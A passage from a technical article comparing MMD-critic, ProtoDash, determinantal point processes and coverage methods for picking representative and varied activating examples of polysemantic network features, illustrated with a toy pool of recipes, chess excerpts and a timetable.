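where $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms. Its log determinant is higher when the criticisms differ more from one another, so this term discourages the method from picking the same oddity several times. The search is greedy again.

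The table gives the witness values of the remaining excerpts in the toy pool for three sets of prototypes.

| Prototypes | Other recipes | Other chess excerpts | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, A2 | −0.033 | −0.007 | 0.100 |
| A1, B1 | 0.100 | −0.140 | 0.100 |
| A1, A2, A3 (the top-3 display) | −0.300 | 0.260 | 0.100 |

With the three prototypes from the greedy search, the first criticism is the timetable. The reader then sees two recipes and a chess excerpt, with the timetable labelled as something the prototypes don't cover. These four excerpts cover all three kinds of input, which four random excerpts would do only 30% of the time. The labels also show which excerpt is the exception, which the reader couldn't tell from the mixed display of A1, B1 and C.

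With only two prototypes, the first criticism is another chess excerpt, even though chess already has a prototype. Chess makes up half of the prototypes but only 30% of the pool, so the prototypes over-represent it. Because of the absolute value, over-representation counts as much as under-representation. A reader would probably mistake the second chess excerpt for an example of what the prototypes left out.

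The third row keeps the usual top-k display and adds criticisms to it. This is easy to do because the witness function can be computed for prototypes chosen by any method. If we select criticisms by the function's absolute value, the first one is a fourth recipe, which makes the display worse. Using the signed value instead gives a chess excerpt, which the display lacked.

At least one later description of the method makes the small change of using signed values, perhaps unintentionally. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets (2020)* describes criticisms as the points with the largest witness values and doesn't mention the absolute value. The signed version seems better for explaining polysemantic features, since a secondary sense that the display leaves out always has a positive value. However, the reader then gets no warning about prototypes that are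 less typical than they look.

The determinant term can also overwhelm the witness values. Suppose we ask for three criticisms of A1, B1 and A2. The first is the timetable. The second is a recipe, which adds 0.033 and leaves the determinant unchanged because it has no similarity with the timetable. A second recipe would add another 0.033, but it would reduce the log determinant by 1.02 (the determinant falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36). To make up for this, its witness value would have to be above 1, which is impossible when similarities lie between 0 and 1. The third criticism is therefore a chess excerpt, with a witness value of almost zero. After the first pick, the method is choosing varied examples more than badly represented ones, so it is worth checking the witness values too and ignoring criticisms whose values are tiny.

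A lone outlier like the timetable has a witness value of only $1/n$, since it resembles nothing but itself. That is enough for it to be chosen as a criticism in a pool of ten, but the value shrinks as the pool grows. *Localizing Global Discrepancies (2026)* explains more generally that the witness function measures a coherent difference between two distributions, "not isolated improbability".

The method may also work poorly on high-dimensional data. According to *Model Criticism in Latent Space (2017)*, estimates of the witness function are poor in high dimensions, and Lloyd and Ghahramani themselves suggested reducing the number of dimensions first. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so this advice applies to most pools of excerpts.

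### Does the guarantee hold?

Greedy searches can go wrong, because an early choice that looks good may rule out a better combination. Part of the appeal of MMD-critic is a theorem that limits the damage. It covers functions of sets that have three properties:

- *Normalized*: the value of the empty set is 0.
- *Monotone*: adding an item never lowers the value.
- *Submodular*: returns diminish, so an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one.

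Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that the greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any such function. Gao (2017) adds in slides on the paper that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

Kim and colleagues prove that $J$ is monotone and submodular under certain conditions on the kernel. No similarity may be negative, every example must have the same similarity $K^*$ with itself, and each example's similarities to all the others must add up to less than $K^*$. The last condition is the strictest. Any two different examples must satisfy

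$$K(x_i,x_j) \le \frac{K^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

For the toy pool, $K^*$ is 1 and $n$ is 10, so the limit is 1/1177, or about 0.00085. The similarity between two recipes is 0.8, more than 900 times the limit. For a pool of 1,000, the limit is about one billionth.

The limit is milder if we only want a few prototypes. Szabó (2017), who works through the proof in slides of his own, gives the version for a budget of $m$:

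$$K(x_i,x_j) \le \frac{n\,K^*}{(m+1)\left[\,n(m^2+3m+1) - 2(m^2+2m)\,\right]}$$

The limit is 0.016 for three prototypes from the toy pool and 0.0007 for ten prototypes from a pool of 1,000. Any real pool of activating examples will break these limits, because its members share whatever makes the feature activate.

Whether the Gaussian kernel, $K(x,y) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, satisfies this condition depends on its width. Szabó shows that the condition holds once $\gamma$ is large enough, because the similarity between any two different examples then shrinks towards zero. One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS (2016) wrote that the objectives are submodular for kernels of this type, without mentioning the width. The documentation of DEEL's *Prototypes*, a current explainability library, also omits the width when it states that the Gaussian kernel satisfies the condition.

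But this also destroys the information the method needs. To bring a similarity of 0.8 down to 0.00085, $\gamma$ has to grow about 32-fold, and two recipes would then look almost as different as a recipe and a timetable. When all similarities between different examples are close to zero, $J(S)$ is close to $2/n - 1/m$ for *every* subset of size $m$. So the condition holds only where the objective barely differs between subsets of the same size.

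Even there, the theorem doesn't quite hold, because $J$ isn't monotone. The empty set has a value of 0, but with $m = 1$ the formula gives $2/n - 1$, which is −0.8 for a pool of ten. The first prototype therefore lowers $J$. The proof's formulas divide by the number of prototypes already chosen, so they don't cover this first step, when that number is zero.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so $J$ could still be monotone and have diminishing returns on a pool that breaks them, but on the toy pool it has neither property. Adding the timetable to A1 and B1 lowers $J$ from 0.260 to 0.240, so $J$ isn't monotone even after the first step. Adding it to A1, B1 and A2 raises $J$ from 0.329 to 0.330. The timetable therefore adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

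The guarantee doesn't apply to the objective for criticisms either. Szabó explains that this objective is submodular because it is the sum of separate witness values and a log determinant, which are both submodular. But it isn't monotone, since adding a second recipe to the criticisms lowers it by about 1.

I would argue that losing the guarantee matters less than it sounds, because 63% of the best $J$ isn't much of a promise anyway.

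In the toy pool, a display of two recipes and the timetable scores 0.222, which is more than 63% of 0.329 (0.208). That display would satisfy the theorem's bound even though it leaves out chess.

### What the greedy search is still good for

A different result supports the search without assuming submodularity. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy (2021)* studies a version that gives every chosen example equal weight and may choose the same example twice. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which MMD² exceeds its lowest possible value after $t$ picks. If no similarity is negative or greater than $K^*$, then

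$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \left(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\right)\Delta_t + \frac{2K^*}{(t+1)^2}$$

Each pick removes a fraction of the remaining error and adds a small new error. Over repeated picks, this gives the bound $\Delta_t \le 2K^*(1+\ln t)/t$, which falls towards zero as the display grows. When the method chooses from the pool it is trying to match, the lowest possible MMD² is zero, so the bound applies to MMD² itself.

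The bound is loose, though. With $K^* = 1$ and ten picks it allows an MMD² of 0.66, while ten random draws average less than 0.1 in any pool. So the theory shows that the greedy search can't go badly wrong over many picks, but examples and experiments are needed to justify preferring it to random sampling. For a small pool, one can also compare the greedy choice directly with the best subset, as in the toy calculation.

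Kim and colleagues listed weaker conditions on the kernel as future work. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights (2017)* introduced the ProtoDash method, which addresses this problem by giving the prototypes unequal weights.

### The handwritten-digit test

The main experiment used the USPS dataset of handwritten digits. The idea was that good prototypes should be enough to classify new images. Each new image gets the label of the prototype it resembles most, and the test error is the share of images that get the wrong label. Kim and colleagues compared images by their raw pixels, with two kernels:

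- The *global* kernel is an ordinary Gaussian kernel.
- The *local* kernel is the same, except that images of different digits have similarity 0. It therefore uses the labels.

With up to about 4,000 prototypes, MMD-critic did as well as or better than K-medoids, a standard clustering method whose cluster centres are real examples, and the method in Bien and Tibshirani's *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (2011). Its advantage was largest when it had chosen few prototypes. The global kernel, which doesn't use labels, did slightly better than the local one, which does. This is encouraging because nobody has labels for the senses of a feature.

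One reviewer pointed out that the local kernel needs the labels of the test images too. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using the global kernel for all test images, since the local kernel would trivially achieve perfect accuracy.

The digits resemble a polysemantic feature with ten known senses, so the test is relevant because it measures whether the prototypes cover every group and the main varieties within it. But all ten digits are common in the data, and the number of prototypes reached the thousands. A feature's display contains far fewer examples, and the interesting senses may be rare.

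The test also covered only the prototypes. The paper's evidence for the criticisms is mostly visual, plus a small pilot study with human participants. Among the digits, the prototypes show common ways of writing each number and the criticisms look like outliers. Kim and colleagues also ran the method on photographs of dog breeds, representing each one by a vector of 2,048 numbers from an image classifier. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In the terms used for features, these are mostly facets of one sense, not separate senses.

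Another reviewer objected that the criticism step looks like outlier selection, but the paper compares it only with methods for choosing prototypes, which the reviewer called "straw-men". The objection seems fair, and Kim and colleagues' own slides list a comparison with outlier methods, using human participants, as future work.

*MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method partly comparable to MMD-critic. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in a graph. It then scores each image by removing it and its neighbours from the dataset and measuring how much the MMD changes when only that image is put back. The method chooses images whose scores differ sharply from their neighbours' scores as criticisms, and takes prototypes from regions where the scores agree.

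Anirudh and colleagues repeated the digit test with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. MARGIN's prototypes were competitive with MMD-critic's, and clearly better when neither method used labels. They then trained the classifier on criticisms alone, reasoning that criticisms should be the least useful examples for classifying ordinary images. MARGIN's criticisms produced much higher errors than MMD-critic's, which the researchers considered a better result.

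This suggests that MMD-critic's criticisms are less unusual than they could be, which fits the toy calculation, where the absolute value and the determinant both led the method to select ordinary recipes and chess excerpts. But a high error is a questionable goal, because a set of illegible scribbles would also produce very high errors, as would a set that left out half of the digits. For explaining a feature, the best criticisms show a reader the inputs that the prototypes missed. A criticism from a neglected sense would help classify the other members of that sense, so a low error from a few criticisms could be a good sign.

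## What do the weights in ProtoDash add?

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so it can show that recipes outnumber chess excerpts only by displaying more recipes. ProtoDash instead gives each prototype a weight. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) presented the method as a generalization of MMD-critic. A later revision added a fourth author and was retitled *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*.

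### The objective and the algorithm

Let $K$ be the table of similarities, $\mu_j$ the average similarity of example $j$ to the whole pool, and $w_j \ge 0$ the weight of example $j$, which is zero unless $j$ is a prototype. ProtoDash looks for the prototypes and weights that maximize

$$l(w) = w^T\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^T K w$$

Maximizing $l$ is the same as minimizing MMD² between the pool and the weighted prototypes. If every weight is $1/m$, $l$ is half of MMD-critic's $J$, so ProtoDash adds only the freedom to choose the weights. They can't be negative, because a reader would not know how to interpret a negatively weighted "typical" example.

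The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no prototypes and all weights at zero.
2. For each remaining example, compute the gradient $g_j = \mu_j - \sum_i K_{ji} w_i$. This is the rate at which $l$ would rise if example $j$ began to receive some weight.
3. Add the example with the largest gradient.
4. Refit the weights of all the prototypes together, so that $l$ is as large as possible.
5. Repeat until the set has the desired size, or until a new prototype improves $l$ by less than some threshold.

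The gradient is MMD-critic's witness function with fitted weights instead of equal ones. ProtoDash therefore picks the example that the current prototypes under-represent most as its next *prototype*. The signed version of MMD-critic would pick that example as its first *criticism*.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues compare ProtoDash with a more thorough search, ProtoGreedy, which refits the weights once for every candidate and keeps the candidate with the best result. To choose ten prototypes from a pool of 1,000, ProtoGreedy solves 9,955 fitting problems, while ProtoDash solves ten. Computing a gradient is much faster than solving a fitting problem, since it takes only one multiplication per prototype. In their experiments the two methods gave almost indistinguishable results, and ProtoDash was more than three times faster on a large retail dataset and orders of magnitude faster on handwritten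 digits.

### The weights in the toy pool

At the first step all weights are zero, so the gradients are simply the average similarities to the pool.

| Step | Gradient of unchosen recipes | Gradient of unchosen chess excerpts | Gradient of the timetable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.10 | A1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | B1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.10 | A2 or C |

A1 gets a weight of 0.5. That lowers the gradient of the other recipes to 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, so chess comes next, with a weight of 0.26. In the third step, a second recipe and the timetable tie. They would not tie under ProtoGreedy, which takes the refitting into account, because a second recipe raises $l$ by 0.014 and the timetable by only 0.005. With ProtoDash, the order of the list may decide which is picked third, and the other is picked fourth.

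After two picks, the weights are 0.5 and 0.26. From these, a reader can infer that the feature responds to recipes about twice as often as to chess, which is correct (the shares are 60% and 30%) and which A1 and B1 alone would not show. The weights also improve the summary by the method's own measure, since MMD² for these two prototypes falls from 0.128 with equal weights to 0.070 with fitted ones. That is close to the 0.059 that MMD-critic needs three prototypes to reach.

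Still, a weight isn't quite a share. Suppose that a sense has share $p$ of a pool of $n$ examples, that its members all have similarity $s$ to one another and none to other senses, and that it has a single prototype. The weight of that prototype is

$$w = s\,p + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

For chess this is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.26. If the chess excerpts had a similarity of only 0.4 to one another, the weight would be 0.18, although chess would be just as common. A low weight can therefore mean that a sense is rare or that its excerpts are not very similar to one another. The weights also don't add up to 1 (here they total 0.76), and Gurumoorthy and colleagues leave requiring them to do so to future work.

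Things get more confusing when one sense has several prototypes, because they divide its weight between them.

| Prototypes | Weight of each recipe | Weight of the chess excerpt | Weight of the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | |
| A1, B1, A2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | |
| A1, B1, C | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| A1, B1, A2, C | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| A1, B1, A2, C, A3 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

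With five prototypes, the chess excerpt has the highest weight, so a reader who compared only the individual weights would think that chess was the main sense. The three recipes have a combined weight of 0.58, but adding them up requires knowing that they belong together. When the groups already have labels, running the method on each group separately avoids the problem, as *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) does with the classes of a training set. We can't do this for a feature, because the labels would be the senses we are trying to discover.

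Like MMD-critic, ProtoDash ignores activations, but weighting each excerpt's contribution to $\mu$ by its activation would fix this. The first two prototypes are then still A1 and B1, but their weights are 0.66 and 0.16, which are closer to each sense's share of the total activation (78% and 18%). The six recipes also no longer tie, because A1 has the highest gradient. The drawback is that the timetable, which barely activates the feature, no longer ties with the second recipe and is selected later.

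### A guarantee for any kernel

ProtoDash's guarantee holds for any positive definite kernel, meaning one for which the weighted sum of similarities in the definition of a kernel is strictly positive unless all the weights are zero. A Gaussian kernel of any width qualifies, as long as no two examples are identical. MMD-critic's theorem, by contrast, requires different examples to have almost no similarity.

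Let $f(S)$ be the largest value of $l$ we can get by weighting the prototypes in $S$. Adding a prototype never lowers $f$, because we can always give the new one a weight of zero. This fixes one defect of $J$, which can fall when we add the timetable to the set.

What $f$ lacks in general is submodularity (diminishing returns), since two examples can be worth more together than the sum of what each adds alone. The *submodularity ratio* measures how bad this gets. For a set $L$ of prototypes and a set $S$ of possible additions, it is

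$$\gamma_{L,S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\big(f(L\cup\{i\})-f(L)\big)}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the gains from making each addition on its own, and the denominator is the gain from making them all at once. A function is submodular if the ratio is never below 1, and *weakly submodular* if it is always above some positive number $\gamma$. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that $f$ is weakly submodular, so ProtoGreedy reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible value.

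ProtoDash needs a separate proof because it doesn't pick the candidate with the largest gain. The revised paper improves on the original bound and shows that

$$f(S_{\text{ProtoDash}}) \ge \left(1 - e^{-c/C}\right) f(S_{\text{best}})$$

When every example has similarity 1 with itself, $C$ is 1. The constant $c$ depends on how nearly redundant the examples can be. It is the smallest value of $v^TKv$ over unit vectors $v$ with at most $2m$ nonzero entries, where $m$ is the number of prototypes.

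In the toy pool, $c$ is smallest when two recipes are compared, at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This guarantees that ProtoDash reaches at least 18% of the best score. It actually reaches 100% if the third pick is a recipe and 95% if it is the timetable. The guarantee is weak, since even a display of just one chess excerpt would exceed it, with 20%. If the pool contains two near-copies with a similarity of 0.99, $c$ falls to 0.01 or less and the guarantee to at most 1%. Pools of activating examples often contain such pairs, so the theorem isn't much more useful here than MMD-critic's, although it is more general. ProtoDash therefore has to be judged by what it selects in practice.

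### Are the lowest-weighted prototypes criticisms?

Gurumoorthy and colleagues see the weights as a way to find prototypes and criticisms within a single framework. They describe criticisms as the examples "farthest (or least weighted)" from the prototypes, and call them outliers in the revised abstract. These descriptions don't always fit the same examples.

The prototype with the lowest weight is sometimes an exception, but not always. With the four prototypes A1, B1, A2 and C, the timetable has the lowest weight, 0.10, and it is the exception. With only A1, B1 and A2, chess has the lowest weight, at 0.26 against 0.28 for each recipe. Labelling the lowest-weighted prototype as a criticism would then present a sense with 30% of the pool as an exception. A typical example can also have a low weight because the set already contains a near-copy of it.

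MMD-critic defines criticisms as examples that the prototypes represent poorly, so they always come from outside the set of prototypes. A ProtoDash prototype with a low weight, by contrast, is part of the summary and by construction helps it match the pool. Choosing the examples farthest from the prototypes is closer to MMD-critic's idea, but distance doesn't measure how many other examples lie nearby. A group of fifty excerpts that the prototypes don't cover could be as far away as a single stray excerpt, and the group matters more to someone explaining a feature.

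A safer option would be to compute the gradient once more after the final refit and show the examples where it is largest. For A1 and B1, these are the other recipes and the timetable, each with a gradient of 0.1. With the fitted weights, this doesn't select a second chess excerpt, as MMD-critic wrongly does. But because the timetable and the recipes have the same gradient, the reader would still need some sign of which one is new.

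The evidence that ProtoDash finds good criticisms is weak. Gurumoorthy and colleagues ran ProtoDash and MMD-critic on images of one handwritten digit at a time and compared a few of the images by eye. They thought ProtoDash's odd zeros looked worse than MMD-critic's, and that ProtoDash ranked the badly written sevens more sensibly.

### Choosing from one dataset to represent another

The objective does not require the prototypes to come from the data they summarize. ProtoDash can take candidates from a *source* set and compute $\mu$ from a different *target* set, to find the source examples that best represent the target. Gurumoorthy and colleagues had in mind a retailer that has far more regular customers than loyalty members and wants to find the regular customers who most resemble the members.

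For a feature, the source could be a reference corpus that researchers know well, and the target could be the feature's activating examples in a new corpus. Suppose the reference excerpts are the toy pool, and the feature activates on two recipes and eight chess excerpts in the new corpus. The first prototype is now a chess excerpt with weight 0.64, and the second is a recipe with weight 0.16. Researchers see excerpts they already know, and can tell from the weights that the balance between the senses has reversed.

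This works only if the reference corpus contains something similar. If half of the new excerpts came from legal contracts, no reference excerpt could represent them. The chess prototype would get a weight of 0.4, and the only sign of the contracts in the display would be that the weights added up to much less than before. Computing the gradient for the new excerpts would reveal the problem, since a contract would score 0.42 and a chess excerpt 0.10. This check would be worthwhile for units like BERT's neuron 221, whose excerpts show songs in one corpus and dated events in another.

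The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The source was always 1,500 images with a normal mixture of digits. Each target set had 5,420 images, with either an equal mixture of digits or a single digit making up 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of the images. Each method chose 200 prototypes, and the researchers used these to classify the target images, as in MMD-critic's digit test.

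On the balanced target, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than K-medoids clustering. As the target became more skewed, ProtoDash improved greatly, while K-medoids and MMD-critic hardly changed. When the target contained a single digit, almost all the images ProtoDash chose were of that digit.

This comparison favors ProtoDash because the other two methods chose their prototypes without using the target. In an appendix to the first version of the paper, Gurumoorthy and colleagues adapted MMD-critic to aim at the target. It did better than the original MMD-critic but still worse than ProtoDash. With a single-digit target, ProtoDash was about 10% more likely to choose images of the right digit. To get that result, it first selected two or three times as many prototypes as necessary and then kept those with the highest weights. Much of ProtoDash's improvement therefore seems to come from aiming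 at the target, which doesn't require weights, and a smaller part from the weights.

The retail experiment is stronger evidence that the weights help. For each method, a model was trained to predict customers' spending from data on the loyalty members plus about 1.5 million regular customers that the method selected. The error with ProtoDash's selection was less than half that with the adapted MMD-critic's. Random customers with fitted weights also did worse than ProtoDash, so the weights aren't enough without a good selection. Of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights in 2016, 83 became loyalty members in 2017. The year before, only 9,878 of nearly 80 million customers had made that switch, so the highest weights went to customers who resembled the target group.

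A study of American health surveys applied ProtoDash to 40 questionnaires, on subjects such as diet, depression and income, that the same 5,924 people had answered. For each questionnaire, ProtoDash chose ten people as prototypes, and the researchers measured how well those ten represented the answers to each of the other questionnaires. The prototypes that best represented the income answers were those chosen from the early childhood questionnaire, followed by those from the occupation questionnaire.

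Gurumoorthy and colleagues overstate this result when they say that early childhood "most affects" income, because the ranking shows only that the two sets of answers vary together. But the design would work well for network features. Researchers could choose prototypes using one embedding of the excerpts, then measure how well those prototypes represent the pool under another embedding, such as the network's own internal vectors. A poor match would suggest that the display depends heavily on the choice of embedding.

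## How do determinantal point processes and other diversity methods choose a subset?

A determinantal point process (DPP) rewards variety directly, whereas MMD-critic and ProtoDash choose varied examples only as a side effect of matching the pool's average. DPPs come from physics, where they describe fermions, particles such as electrons that tend not to be found close together. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) applies the same mathematics to choosing varied search results, sentences for summaries and stories for news timelines.

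### Why a determinant measures variety

A DPP gives every subset $Y$ of the pool a probability:

$$P(Y) \propto \det(L_Y)$$

Here $L$ is a kernel, a table with one row and one column per example, and $L_Y$ contains only the rows and columns for the examples in $Y$. The definition of a kernel ensures that the determinant of $L_Y$ is never negative.

Two examples are enough to show how it works. If each has similarity 1 with itself and the two have similarity $s$ with each other, then

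$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

The determinant is 1 for a recipe and a line of chess commentary from the toy pool, 0.36 for two recipes, and 0.02 for near-copies with a similarity of 0.99. It is 0 for identical examples, so a DPP never selects both. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two examples' vectors span, which gets flatter as the vectors turn towards each other. For three examples it is a squared volume, and the idea extends to larger sets.

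The volume also reflects redundancy that does not appear in any pair of examples. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) point out in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* that one item may be a simple combination of two others. Suppose a recipe excerpt and a chess excerpt have vectors at right angles, and the vector for an excerpt about a chess-themed cake lies exactly halfway between them. The cake excerpt's similarity to each is only 0.71, less than the similarity between two ordinary recipes. But the three vectors lie in a single plane, so their volume is zero and the DPP never selects all three together.

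### Adding the activations

None of this involves the activations yet, but DPPs have a natural place for them. We can split the kernel into a quality $q_i$ for each example, which measures how much we want it regardless of the others, and a similarity $S_{ij}$:

$$L_{ij} = q_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \det(L_Y) = \Big(\prod_{i\in Y} q_i^2\Big)\det(S_Y)$$

An example's quality is the length of its vector, and the similarities between examples depend on the angles between their vectors. Chen and colleagues were recommending items to users, so they used an item's predicted relevance as its quality. For a feature, the obvious measure of an example's quality is its activation or some function of it.

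An ordinary DPP can select any number of examples. With every quality set to 1, a random draw from the toy pool contains 3.2 excerpts on average, and increasing the qualities raises this average. A display usually has a fixed size, so we can use a *k-DPP*, which considers only subsets with exactly $k$ members. Multiplying all the qualities by the same number then doesn't change the selection probabilities, because it multiplies every determinant by the same factor.

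The table gives the determinants for the main candidates when we choose three excerpts from the toy pool.

| Quality | A1, B1, C | A1, A2, B1 | A1, A2, A3 | Most probable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1 for every excerpt) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.104 | One of each kind |
| Square root of the activation | 80 | 129.6 | 74.9 | A1, A2, B1 |
| Activation | 6,400 | 46,656 | 53,914 | A1, A2, A3 |

If all examples have equal quality, the best sets contain a recipe, a chess excerpt and the timetable, and all 18 such sets tie. If quality is the square root of the activation, the best set is the same mixture that MMD-critic chose. If quality is the activation itself, the best set is the top-3 display again, even though the method was designed to produce variety.

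Weighting by activation can outweigh diversity. A3 has twice the activation of B1, and the formula squares the quality, so replacing B1 with A3 multiplies the determinant by 4, while the loss of variety divides it by only 3.5. The theory doesn't determine what power of the activation to use as the quality, and the choice changes the best set. If the quality is the activation raised to a power $t$, the best set has one excerpt of each kind for $t$ below about 0.34, two recipes and a chess excerpt for $t$ between 0.34 and 0.90, and three recipes above that.

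Chen and colleagues add a setting $\theta$ between 0 and 1 to control the balance. With activations $a_i$ as the relevance, their method maximizes

$$\theta\sum_{i\in Y} a_i + (1-\theta)\log\det(S_Y)$$

The second term is the same one that MMD-critic uses to keep its criticisms varied. With an even balance of $\theta = 0.5$, the method produces the top-3 display for the toy pool. If we divide all the activations by 10, the same setting produces one excerpt of each kind. Unlike the k-DPP with activation as quality, this version depends on the units. Because features can have very different activation ranges, anyone using one value of $\theta$ for many features should at least put their activations on a common scale.

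Text embeddings can have negative similarities, and two vectors that point in opposite directions have a determinant of 0, just as identical ones do. Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing each similarity $s$ with $(1+s)/2$. In the toy pool, this raises the similarity between recipes from 0.8 to 0.9 and the similarity between unrelated excerpts from 0 to 0.5. With activation as the quality, the determinant is now 18,144 for A1, A2 and B1 and 14,515 for the top three, so this routine fix is enough to bring chess back into the display.

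### Drawing a subset at random or finding the best one

You can use a DPP either to draw a subset at random according to its probabilities or to look for the most probable subset. Random drawing is easy because exact algorithms can do it without listing every subset. In the toy pool, random drawing gives quite different results from the most probable set.

| How three excerpts are drawn | Chance of including chess | Chance of including the timetable |
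|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 71% | 30% |
| k-DPP, equal quality | 85% | 50% |
| k-DPP, square root of the activation | 76% | 25% |
| k-DPP, activation | 63% | 10% |

Even with activation as the quality, 63% of draws include chess, although the most probable set doesn't. No single set with chess is as probable as the top three, but there are many more sets with chess. Still, a uniform random draw would include chess more often. If the purpose of the DPP is to find secondary senses, a strong activation weight can defeat that purpose even when we sample.

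Random draws also make displays less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of activating examples can account for much of the variation in a description's score. Several draws from a k-DPP would show a reader more of the pool, but a published display probably needs to be reproducible, which favours the most probable set.

Finding that set is hard, however. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. In practice, people use a greedy search. Chen and colleagues' version works as follows:

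1. Give each example a score equal to its squared quality, $d_i^2 = q_i^2$.
2. Choose the example with the highest score.
3. Lower the score of each remaining example by the part of its vector that the chosen examples already account for.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is large enough.

An example's score is the squared length of the part of its vector that is new relative to the examples already chosen. The determinant of the final set is the product of the scores its examples had when they were chosen. The next table shows the best score of each kind at each step in the toy pool.

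| Quality | Step | Best recipe | Best chess excerpt | Timetable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the activation | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | A1 |
| | 2 | 3.24 | 4 | 2 | B1 |
| | 3 | 3.24 | 1.26 | 2 | A2 |
| Activation | 1 | 100 | 16 | 4 | A1 |
| | 2 | 29.2 | 16 | 4 | A2 |
| | 3 | 18.5 | 16 | 4 | A3 |

In the first case, choosing A1 lowers A2's score from 9 to 3.24, which is low enough for a chess example to be chosen. In the second case, A2 starts at 81 and is still ahead after the same proportional cut. The fourth pick would be B1, however, whereas a top-k display would not show a chess example until seventh place.

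The greedy search finds the best set of three for all three kinds of quality here, but that isn't guaranteed in general. As with MMD-critic's criticisms, the log determinant doesn't meet the conditions of the 63% theorem. Chen and colleagues describe the theoretical guarantees as relatively weak and say people use the greedy search because it performs well. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* also cites frequent reports of near-optimal results.

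Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses $N$ examples from a pool of $M$ in time proportional to $N^2M$, whereas earlier exact versions took time proportional to $M^4$. In tests on a laptop with up to 6,000 random items, it was about 100 times faster than an earlier exact method and made the same choices. It needs only the similarities between the chosen examples and the rest, which for ten examples from a pool of 1,000 is about 10,000 similarities out of a million. Random draws take longer because they first require a decomposition of the whole similarity table, which takes time proportional to $M^3$.

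Chen and colleagues also describe a version for long displays that compares each candidate only with the most recent picks, because a reader sees only part of a long list at a time. If we compare only with the previous pick and use the square root of the activation, the toy display begins A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. This order shows every chess excerpt early, but a reader could easily conclude that chess is as common as recipes.

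### Methods that cover the pool

A DPP compares the chosen examples only with one another, so if the examples have equal quality, it doesn't matter whether one has fifty neighbours in the pool or none. Other methods check whether each example in the pool is similar to a chosen one. Poché and colleagues call these set cover methods, which look for a small subset that covers a large dataset, and note that the chosen points can serve as prototypes.

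*Facility location* is a standard version. It imagines each example in the pool going to its most similar example in the display, and adds up the similarities:

$$f(Y) = \sum_{i\in \text{pool}} \max_{j\in Y} S_{ij}$$

In the toy pool, a first recipe scores 5 (1 for itself and 0.8 for each of the other five). A chess excerpt then adds 2.6 and the timetable adds 1, while a second recipe would add only 0.2. The best set of three therefore has one excerpt of each kind and scores 8.6 out of a possible 10, compared with 5.4 for the top-3 display.

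The 63% theorem applies to facility location without any of the conditions that cause trouble for MMD-critic. As long as no similarity is negative, adding an example never lowers the score, and the returns always diminish. In the toy pool, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 5.44, which narrowly rules out the top-3 display but not the set of two recipes and the timetable, which scores 6.2 and omits chess.

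*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates facility location with 1,000 points on a plane. Ten points chosen greedily cover the space much better than random sets of ten, each of which misses large regions or includes points that are close together. This is encouraging, but text embeddings have far more than two dimensions. Facility location needs every pairwise similarity in the pool, unlike the greedy DPP search. *A Unified Multi-Faceted Video Summarization System* (2017) suggests saving memory by storing only each item's nearest neighbours.

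*K-medoids*, the clustering baseline for MMD-critic and ProtoDash, chooses its $k$ centres so that the average distance from each example to its nearest centre is as small as possible. If we define distance as 1 minus similarity, this is the same objective as facility location, and k-medoids also picks one excerpt of each kind. (The algorithms differ, though. K-medoids usually starts with some set of centres and improves it by swapping, and can get stuck with a poor set.)

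### Methods that spread across the pool

*Farthest-point selection* starts with any example and repeatedly adds the example whose distance to the nearest chosen example is largest. In the toy pool, the other recipes are at distance 0.2 from A1, while the chess excerpts and the timetable are at distance 1. Starting from A1, the method therefore picks a chess excerpt and the timetable next, in either order.

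Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used farthest-point selection to choose activation vectors for training SAEs and found that it shifted the training data towards long vectors. The same could happen to a display of examples chosen by distances between the network's internal vectors. Scaling the vectors to equal length first would prevent this.

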